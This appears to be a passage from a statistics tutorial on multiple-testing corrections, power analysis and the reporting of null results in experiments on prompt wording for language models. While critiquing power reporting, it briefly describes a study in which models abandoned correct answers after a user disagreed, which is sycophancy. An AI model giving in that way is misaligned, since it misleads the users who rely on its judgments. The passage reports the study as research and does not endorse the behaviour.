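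More questions can restore the lost power. The earlier formula gave 155 questions for 80% power at the 5% level. At a significance level of 0.00625, the first *z* value in the formula rises from 1.96 to 2.73, and the required number of questions rises to about 253. Testing eight rewordings instead of one therefore takes about 60% more questions, as well as seven extra sets of answers.

The procedure should do better when many effects are real, since each discovery makes the next one easier, but it needs reasonable power to make the first discoveries. If all eight rewordings had the 10-point effect, there would be no false positives to prevent. With independent tests, uncorrected testing would then find no significant effects 22% of the time, compared with about 78% for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

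Benjamini and Hochberg found much better results in their simulations, but for stronger effects. In one set of simulations, the real effects ranged from 1.25 to 5 standard errors. With four tests, two of them of real effects, Bonferroni detected 62% of the real effects on average and their procedure detected 70%. With 32 tests, all of real effects, the figures were 42% and 65%. A 10-point shift measured on 40 questions is only about 1.45 standard errors, near the bottom of the simulated range. The advantage over Bonferroni also grew with the number of tests, and a family of eight tests is small.

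### When several borderline results count together

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, whether a rewording's effect is significant can depend on how many other rewordings have the same result. Suppose five of the eight rewordings each change six answers from yes to no and none from no to yes, so each has a p-value of 0.03125, and the other three change no answers. The fifth threshold is 5 × 0.05/8 = 0.03125, so all five are significant. If only four rewordings had this result, none would be significant, because the fourth threshold is 0.025. Holm and Bonferroni reject none in either case, because the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.00625.

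Under Benjamini-Hochberg, a rewording with six one-way changes can lose its significance because a different rewording changed five answers instead of six. The procedure controls an error rate for the whole list, so the threshold for each result depends on how strong the others are. That is defensible when the researcher wants a list of wordings that are mostly worth following up, but it is a poor basis for saying that one particular wording matters. Holm is the better choice when the researcher needs to be confident about each entry.

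In realistic data the difference is usually smaller. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial in which 421 heart-attack patients received one of two clot-dissolving treatments. Nine of the 15 comparisons in one family had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni and Hochberg's method each left three significant, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure left four. The fourth was the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095), the most important of the nine findings.

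Benjamini-Hochberg correction can have little effect when most results are strong. Singh and colleagues recalculated each score with each of the 63 non-empty subsets of its six components. For the mathematics problems, between 84% and 90% of the subsets in each combination of model and set-up gave a significant positive score. Benjamini-Hochberg left this range unchanged, because with so many small p-values its thresholds are close to 0.05. Holm correction lowered the range to between 65% and 84%.

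### Eight comparisons with the same original answers

The proof above assumes independent tests, but the eight comparisons share the same 40 original answers. When the wording has no effect and every answer is a separate random draw, any two net shifts have a correlation of 0.5, because half the noise in each comes from the original answers.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a kind of positive dependence, which roughly means that a larger value of a test statistic for a true null hypothesis never makes large values of the others less likely. Their examples include comparing several treatments with one control group, the same design as comparing eight rewordings with one set of original answers. That example covers only one-sided tests on normally distributed data, and they left open how far the result extends to two-sided tests.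 Their theorem therefore does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate for the two-sided exact McNemar test.

They also give a version that works under any dependence. It replaces *q* with

$$\frac{q}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}}.$$

For eight tests the denominator is about 2.72, so the first threshold falls to 0.0023. Even rewording A's p-value is above that, and a rewording would need ten one-way changes instead of nine to meet it. This correction is more cautious than the experiment needs. For the related test of whether any effect exists, Benjamini and Yekutieli call the worst-case distribution "quite bizarre", and simulations with positively correlated tests have generally found that test conservative. The ordinary procedure is a reasonable choice for rewordings compared with a shared baseline, although nobody has proved its limit on the false discovery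 rate for this exact case.

Even where the limit holds, dependence between tests can make false positives occur together. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which *m* true null hypotheses all share one test, so their p-values are identical and the false discovery rate is exactly *q*. With eight such tests and *q* = 0.05, 95% of experiments would give no false positives and 5% would give eight. Sharing the original answers across comparisons has a similar but much weaker effect. Several rewordings that all shift answers the same way are therefore weaker confirmation of one another than they seem.

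Collecting a new set of answers to the original prompt for each rewording avoids the problem but raises the total number of answers from 360 to 640. The extra answers also give an estimate of the noise floor.

### P-values that can't be small

The corrections so far treat all eight tests alike, but some couldn't have produced a false positive. G changed four answers, so its p-value could not have been below 0.125, whichever direction they changed in. H changed none, so its p-value had to be 1. Counting these tests makes the thresholds stricter without preventing any errors. If all eight rewordings change 10% of answers in each direction and the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a false positive in only about 0.8% of experiments, although the limit is 5%.

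In 1990 Robert Tarone proposed a version of Bonferroni that takes this into account. It finds the smallest whole number *k* for which at most *k* tests could possibly reach a p-value of 0.05/*k*, then uses 0.05/*k* as the threshold. In the invented experiment, four tests could reach 0.05/3 (A, B, D and F), which is too many. Three could reach 0.05/4 (A, D and F), so the threshold is 0.0125, twice the Bonferroni value. The method uses only the number of changed answers, not their direction, so the experimenter isn't choosing tests by their results. Only A passes, but a rewording with eight changes, all in the same direction, would now have passed too. A later extension by Peter Gilbert applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to just the tests that could reach the threshold, and again only A passes.

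Newer methods gain more power by using every p-value that each test could have produced. Rewording B's p-value is 0.0156, which Bonferroni multiplies by eight to get 0.125. But given the numbers of changed answers, the chance of a p-value that low under the null hypothesis is 0.0039 for A and for D, 0.0156 for B, 0.0078 for F and zero for the other four. These chances add up to 0.031, so if the tests were independent, B would be significant even with a correction that limits the chance of any false positive.

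The choice of test can matter more than the choice of correction. The mid-p versions of the eight tests give p-values of 0.002, 0.008, 0.016, 0.021 and 0.031 for A to E, and all five are significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, compared with one when the exact test was used. The proof doesn't cover the mid-p test, which has no guaranteed error rate, but an experimenter who chose it beforehand would have a good case for reporting five effects from the same answers.

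Gong and Wen added a structured instruction to reason step by step and asked a model 25 questions from each of two benchmarks. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 28% to 60%, with a p-value of 0.027 from an approximate McNemar test. On the last-letter task it rose from 0% to 4%, a change of one answer. They didn't correct for the two tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the smaller p-value would have been 0.025, which the mathematics result narrowly misses. But with only one changed answer, the last-letter test could only have given a p-value of 1, so Tarone's method would exclude it and the mathematics result would remain significant. The mathematics result would also have met the 0.025 threshold under an exact test. The reported figures imply that nine answers improved and one got worse, which gives an exact p-value of 0.021.

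### One test of all the rewordings

An experimenter who only wants to know whether rewording matters at all can replace the eight tests with one. Simes' test uses the same thresholds as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and rejects the hypothesis that no rewording has an effect if any p-value passes its threshold. It therefore rejects that hypothesis exactly when the procedure finds at least one effect, so using it instead gains no power.

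A pooled test can do better because it adds up small shifts in the same direction. The net shift, averaged over all eight rewordings, is 11.25 points towards no. To estimate how often chance would produce such an average, a program randomly picks one of each question's nine answers to treat as the original and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times. If no wording changes the model's probabilities, every choice is equally likely, so the test is valid even though all eight comparisons share the same original answers. The result depends on how the changes are spread across questions, which the totals for each rewording don't show.

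If all eight rewordings had the 10-point effect and the comparisons were independent, pooling them would be like testing one rewording on 320 questions, and the power would be above 95%. If the shared original answers gave the comparisons a correlation of 0.5, the eight together would provide less information than two independent comparisons, and the power would be between 40% and 50%. That is still about twice the 22% chance of detecting any effect with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when the comparisons are independent.

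The pooled test supports a less specific conclusion. As Benjamini and Yekutieli point out, rejecting the hypothesis that all the effects are zero doesn't identify which ones are nonzero. Rewordings with opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. The experimenter can run the pooled test first and test individual rewordings only if it is significant. The individual tests still need a correction, because one strong rewording may have produced the pooled result on its own.

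### Claiming that all or some of the effects are negligible

In an equivalence test, a false positive is a wrong claim that an effect is negligible. Correcting the ordinary tests of no effect does not control these errors, so the correction has to cover the equivalence tests themselves. Benjamini and Hochberg mention a related case in the heart-attack trial, where one family consisted of 11 comparisons between the patient groups before treatment. They note that those comparisons were meant to show equivalence, and they apply their procedure to a different family.

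An experimenter doesn't need a correction to claim that all eight rewordings are negligible, as long as each one passes its own equivalence test at the 5% level. If any rewording has an effect as large as the margin, it passes its test at most 5% of the time, so the experimenter makes the false claim at most that often. The earlier claim by Aledhari and colleagues that all 28 pairs of their models were equivalent was of this kind.

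Getting all eight tests to pass takes more questions than getting one to pass. With a flip rate of 20%, a margin of 5 points and no true shift, 685 questions give each test 80% power. If the tests are independent, the chance that all eight pass is only 17%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 97% power for each test, which takes nearly 1,200 questions.

Identifying which rewordings are negligible does require a correction, because each of the eight tests is a chance to make a wrong claim. Rewording H is the best candidate because it changed no answers. Tested alone, it passes at a 10-point margin with a p-value of 0.015. With eight equivalence tests, the first Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 0.00625, which H misses. H could still pass if another rewording met one of the later, larger thresholds, but none does. To meet the first threshold, H would have needed 49 questions with no changed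 answers.

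## How to report power and null results

The term "power analysis" can refer to any of three calculations. A planning calculation, done before collecting data, gives the number of questions needed to detect an assumed effect, such as the 155 questions for a 10-point shift. A sensitivity analysis gives the minimum detectable effect for the number of questions actually used. Observed power is the chance that a repeat of the same experiment would give a significant result if the true effect equaled the estimated one.

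Planning calculations and sensitivity analyses describe the design. Observed power only restates the p-value, so it can't help anyone interpret a null result.

### Observed power and the p-value

Take a test based on the normal distribution, and let *z* be the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The result is significant at the 5% level if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction. If the true effect equals the estimate, the *z* value from a repeat experiment varies around the observed *z* with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the repeat is significant is therefore

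$$\text{observed power} = \Phi(z - 1.96) + \Phi(-z - 1.96),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The two-sided p-value is 2Φ(−|*z*|). Both formulas contain nothing but *z*, so anyone who knows the p-value can work out the observed power.

At p = 0.05, *z* is 1.96, so the first term is Φ(0), or 50%, and the second is negligible. Results from the repeat would be centred on the threshold, so half of them would pass it.

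| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |

Hoenig and Heisey (2001) gave a version of this proof in *The Abuse of Power*, after finding articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting null results. The idea was that a null result with high observed power supports the null hypothesis, but that combination can't occur in a test like this one, because a null result never has an observed power above about 50%.

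Hoenig and Heisey also showed that observed power ranks null results in the wrong order. Of two null results, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, and so is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. For example, if rewording E's true rates were the ones observed, with 12.5% of answers changing to no and none to yes, the exact McNemar test on 40 questions would be significant 38% of the time. For rewording F, with 10% changing each way, it would be significant 1.9% of the time. Someone relying on observed power would take E as the better evidence of no effect, although all of E's changes went the same way and F's split evenly.

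For the exact test, the relation between observed power and the p-value is not exactly one-to-one. F and H both have p = 1, but H's observed power is zero because H changed no answers. Observed power still contains no information beyond the counts.

### Power calculations after the experiment

Observed power is misleading because it is calculated from the effect size the study itself observed. When surgeons wanted reporting guidelines to require it, Gelman (2018) replied that calculating power after the data are in is fine, but only with a "scientifically grounded assumed effect size".

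The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* uses simulations to show how far observed power can be from true power. Each simulated experiment had 800 people, half of them treated. When the true effect was 0.05 standard deviations, the true power was about 11%. Some of these experiments still produced large estimates. One estimate was −0.19, which has the wrong sign, and a researcher would have calculated an observed power of 78% from it.

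The same article describes a sound way to use power calculations after a study is finished. A review of business training experiments used the actual sample sizes and variation in profits to calculate the power to detect a 25% or 50% increase in profits. Most of the studies had low power. The reviewers chose those increases because they would matter, without looking at what each study had found. After collecting the answers, the experimenter with 40 questions can likewise calculate the power to detect a 10-point shift, if 10 points is the smallest shift that would change the conclusion.

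Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) defends calculating power after a study more broadly. It accepts that observed power can't explain a single null result, but points out that a study's true power is the same before and after the data arrive. If an estimate is too noisy to give the power of a finished study, it is also too noisy for planning the next one. In its example, an estimated effect of 0.43 standard deviations had a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.80, which corresponds to power from 6% to 99%.

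That argument is correct, but it supports distrusting plans based on small pilots more than it supports reporting observed power. Replication Index also describes two uses of observed power that the objection doesn't rule out. A single very strong result, such as *z* = 6, shows that the power was high, and estimates from many studies together can show that a literature has too many significant results. Neither use applies to one null result from 40 questions.

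### The 2.8 rule

The minimum detectable effect has a simple approximation. As in the formula for the number of questions, 80% power requires a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond the significance threshold of 1.96:

$$\text{minimum detectable effect} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \mathrm{SE} = 2.8 \times \mathrm{SE}.$$

For 90% power the multiplier is 3.24. At the Bonferroni threshold for eight rewordings, the multiplier for 80% power is about 3.6.

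Some authors use a similar name for a different quantity. *Sample Size Justification* defines the "minimal statistically detectable effect" as the smallest observed effect that can be significant, which is only 1.96 standard errors in a test of this kind. If the true effect were exactly that size, the test would miss it half the time.

The World Bank article recommends reporting the 2.8 figure because it depends only on the standard error, which varies much less between experiments than the estimate does. This holds in its simulations with 800 people, but not with 40 paired yes/no answers, where the standard error and the estimate are both calculated from the few answers that changed. In the invented experiment, the figure is about 20 points for rewording F, 15 for E and zero for H, although all three tests used the same 40 questions. A figure of zero would mean that the experiment could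 detect any effect, however small.

The figure for E is also too low. If a rewording turned 14.6% of answers to no and none to yes, the exact test would detect the effect only about 54% of the time. The rule treats the number of changed answers as varying smoothly around its average, but the exact test needs at least six changes to reach significance, and E produced five. An exact calculation, like the one that gave 19 points for changes in one direction, avoids this problem. The experimenter has to report the assumed flip rate with the result, because more changes in the opposite direction raise the detectable effect.

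The rule also fails when a t-test has very few observations. With three paired differences, as in Guo and colleagues' comparison of three runs, the multiplier is about 5.4 instead of 2.8. With 40 numerical differences it is 2.9, which is close enough for most purposes.

### A detectable effect is not an upper limit

Even if an experiment could detect a shift of 20 points, a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the true shift is smaller than that. Hoenig and Heisey give a counterexample in which an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255 narrowly misses significance. Its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. If the true effect were 4, the test would have been significant 97% of the time, yet 4 is inside the interval. The inference from power fails because it uses only the fact that the result wasn't significant, not how close it came.

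The exclusion bound is the largest effect that the data leave open. It is the smallest margin that would contain the whole 90% confidence interval, which equals the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. For a null result, the bound can be anywhere from 1.645 to about 3.6 standard errors, while the detectable effect is always 2.8 standard errors. The bound is larger than the detectable effect whenever the p-value is below about 0.25.

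Hoenig and Heisey also object to a two-part rule under which an effect counts as negligible if the result is non-significant and the power to detect an important effect was high. Suppose a rewording flips 20% of answers and the observed net shift is 1 point. With 1,000 questions, the result is not significant and the power to detect a 5-point shift is 94%, so the shift counts as negligible. With 10,000 questions, the same shift is significant and no longer counts as negligible under the rule, even though the 90% interval has narrowed to between 0.3 and 1.7 points. The result passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin in both cases.

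Another of their arguments is weaker. They imagine two experiments with the same estimate but different precision. The more precise one has a smaller detectable effect and is also closer to significance, and they call it nonsensical to treat that result as better evidence for the null hypothesis. Suppose both estimates are 5 points, with standard errors of 3 and 6. The more precise result is stronger evidence against a shift of exactly zero, and also against a large shift, since its exclusion bound is about 10 points instead of 15. Someone who wants to know whether the effect is small should prefer the more precise result. The interval shows the evidence against both zero and a large shift without any power calculation.

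### Achieved power in a study of sycophancy

Three papers from 2026 report power in different ways. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether 200 hotel reviews were truthful or fake. In one condition, the user then disagreed with the model's answer and asked it to reconsider. The paper reports that the share of "truthful" verdicts rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points, but the figures for the six models average 11.2.

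The paper reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for this comparison. This is observed power, which follows from the reported *z* value of 5.72 and so adds no information beyond it.

The paper next gives a more useful figure. With 200 reviews per condition, it had 80% power to detect a Cohen's *h* of at least 0.28 for a single model. That corresponds to a rise from 50% to 64%, or from 92.5% to 98%. The 2.8 rule gives the same *h*, because the standard error with two groups of 200 is 0.1. The paper did not correct for testing six models. With a Bonferroni correction, the detectable *h* would be about 0.35.

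The calculation also treats the two conditions as separate groups of reviews, although each model judged the same 200 in both. About a quarter of verdicts changed after the user disagreed. At that flip rate, a paired test would detect a shift of about 10 points, compared with 14 for the unpaired test when the starting rate is near 50%.

Across six models, Jittham found a correlation of −0.16 (p = 0.77, interval roughly −0.85 to +0.70) between how often each model called reviews truthful at the start and how often it later abandoned a correct answer. Jittham rightly describes this as inconclusive in the section on power. With six models, the correlation would have to be about 0.9 for an 80% chance of detection. But Jittham uses the same result in another appendix to claim that the starting rate does not straightforwardly predict which models give in, and a reader who sees only that claim will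 miss the caveat.

### The detectable effect after correction

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in a Lithuanian workplace survey as if they were particular employees. Most comparisons used 100 employee profiles. The paper's power table, labeled "post-hoc", is actually a sensitivity analysis because it uses the sample size and significance level but none of the estimated effects.

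For one paired comparison at the 5% level, the detectable effect was 0.28 standard deviations. Comparing every pair among 37 models took 666 tests, and at the strictest threshold of the Holm correction the detectable effect rose to 0.48. It rose to 0.50 for another large family of tests, which measured the effect of changing one detail in a profile. Reducing 0.48 to 0.28 would take nearly three times as many profiles. A paper that reported only the uncorrected 0.28 would make its null results look far more informative than they are.

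Changing the employee's gender had an effect of 0.12, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say that the test was underpowered for an effect this small. Their advice to treat the effect as "directional" is harder to justify, because their notation suggests that 0.12 is an absolute size, which has no direction. With 100 profiles, chance alone would produce an average absolute effect of about 0.08, and their comparison of repeated runs gave 0.09.

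### Exclusion bounds in a study of model judges

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, give the fullest account of null results among the three papers. They studied the effect of switching to a newer version of a model that scores research proposals. The two versions often gave different scores, and the researchers ran several experiments to test ways to close the gap or to look for side effects of relying on one judge. The table shows four of the null results, in standard deviations.

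| What the experiment tested | Objects | Estimate | 95% interval | Exclusion bound | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving both versions the same facts | 128 | +0.060 | −0.039 to +0.158 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| Real facts compared with irrelevant ones | 128 | −0.088 | −0.190 to +0.012 | 0.174 | 0.144 |
| Revising proposals with a judge's feedback instead of generic advice | 20 | +0.062 | −0.174 to +0.302 | 0.262 | 0.338 |
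| Naming a known defect, repeated on another pair of judges | 33 | −0.082 | −0.493 to +0.329 | 0.427 | 0.588 |

The comparison of real and irrelevant facts shows why readers need both of the last two columns. That experiment had more than 80% power to detect an effect of 0.15, but its data do not exclude an effect of that size. In the experiment on revising proposals, the bound is smaller than the detectable effect because the estimate was close to zero relative to its standard error.

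The interval is more informative than either number because it shows the direction of the difference. In the comparison of real and irrelevant facts, a positive value would mean that real facts closed more of the gap. The interval reaches only +0.012 on that side, so the data nearly rule out any advantage for real facts. The bound of 0.174 comes from the negative end, where irrelevant facts did better.

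Zhang and Yang explain that these bounds are not claims of equivalence, because they calculated them from the data instead of fixing margins beforehand. An equivalence test can fail, but every result has an exclusion bound, so a researcher who called each effect "equivalent within its bound" would reach that verdict however poor the data were. The bound still accurately summarizes what a result rules out. Readers can compare it with the size of effect that matters to them, and Zhang and Yang say that a result with too large a bound is inconclusive.

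The paper gives the last row of the table as an example but elsewhere calls the same result "null". The original table omits two other non-significant results. One comes from a main planned test and has an estimate of +0.181, with an interval from −0.014 to +0.375. Its exclusion bound would be about 0.34, so it is a good candidate for reporting in the same way.

### What to report

Higgs and Amrhein (2025), in *Giving less power to statistical power*, suggest deciding at the planning stage what each range of possible results would mean in practice. Setting an equivalence margin is one way to do this. The sample then has to be large enough for the interval estimate to separate shifts that matter from those that don't, which power alone doesn't guarantee.

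After the experiment, a report should include:

- the claim, the test, the significance level, the family of tests and any equivalence margin, with a note of which ones the experimenter fixed before seeing the data
- the number of independent questions, the number of answers to each, and the wordings and models
- the number of answers that changed in each direction, for every comparison in the family
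- the effect estimate with its confidence interval, and the exact and adjusted p-values
- the detectable effect at the corrected threshold, with the flip rate it assumes
- the flip rate between repeated runs of the original prompt, or a statement that nobody measured it
- the result of the equivalence test, or an exclusion bound if there was no margin in advance

For rewordings E and F, the smallest detectable effect depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has several thresholds, so the cautious choice is the strictest, 0.00625. At that threshold, the smallest detectable effect rises from 19 to about 27 points if all changes go one way, and to nearly 40 points if another 5% of answers change the other way.

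The simple interval for a net shift is unreliable with so few changes, so the paragraph below uses the exact interval for the share of changed answers that went to no. A report on both rewordings could read:

> We compared eight rewordings with the original wording on the same 40 questions, asking each question once per wording. We used two-sided exact McNemar tests with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the eight tests. Rewording E changed five answers to no and none to yes, a net shift of 12.5 points towards no (p = 0.0625, adjusted p = 0.10). The 95% interval for the long-run share of changes that go to no is 48% to 100%. Rewording F changed four answers each way (p = 1, adjusted p = 1, interval 16% to 84%). At the strictest corrected threshold, this design has 80% power only for net shifts of about 27 points or more, even if all changes go one way. We did not detect a net shift for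 either rewording, but we can't rule out a shift of 10 points. We would need more questions to tell whether E's one-way shift was chance. F changed 20% of the answers, but because we did not repeat the original prompt, we don't know how many of those would have changed anyway.

Many papers would report only that "the wording had no effect". That statement leaves out the counts and would lead a reader to expect the model to answer a question the same way in either wording.
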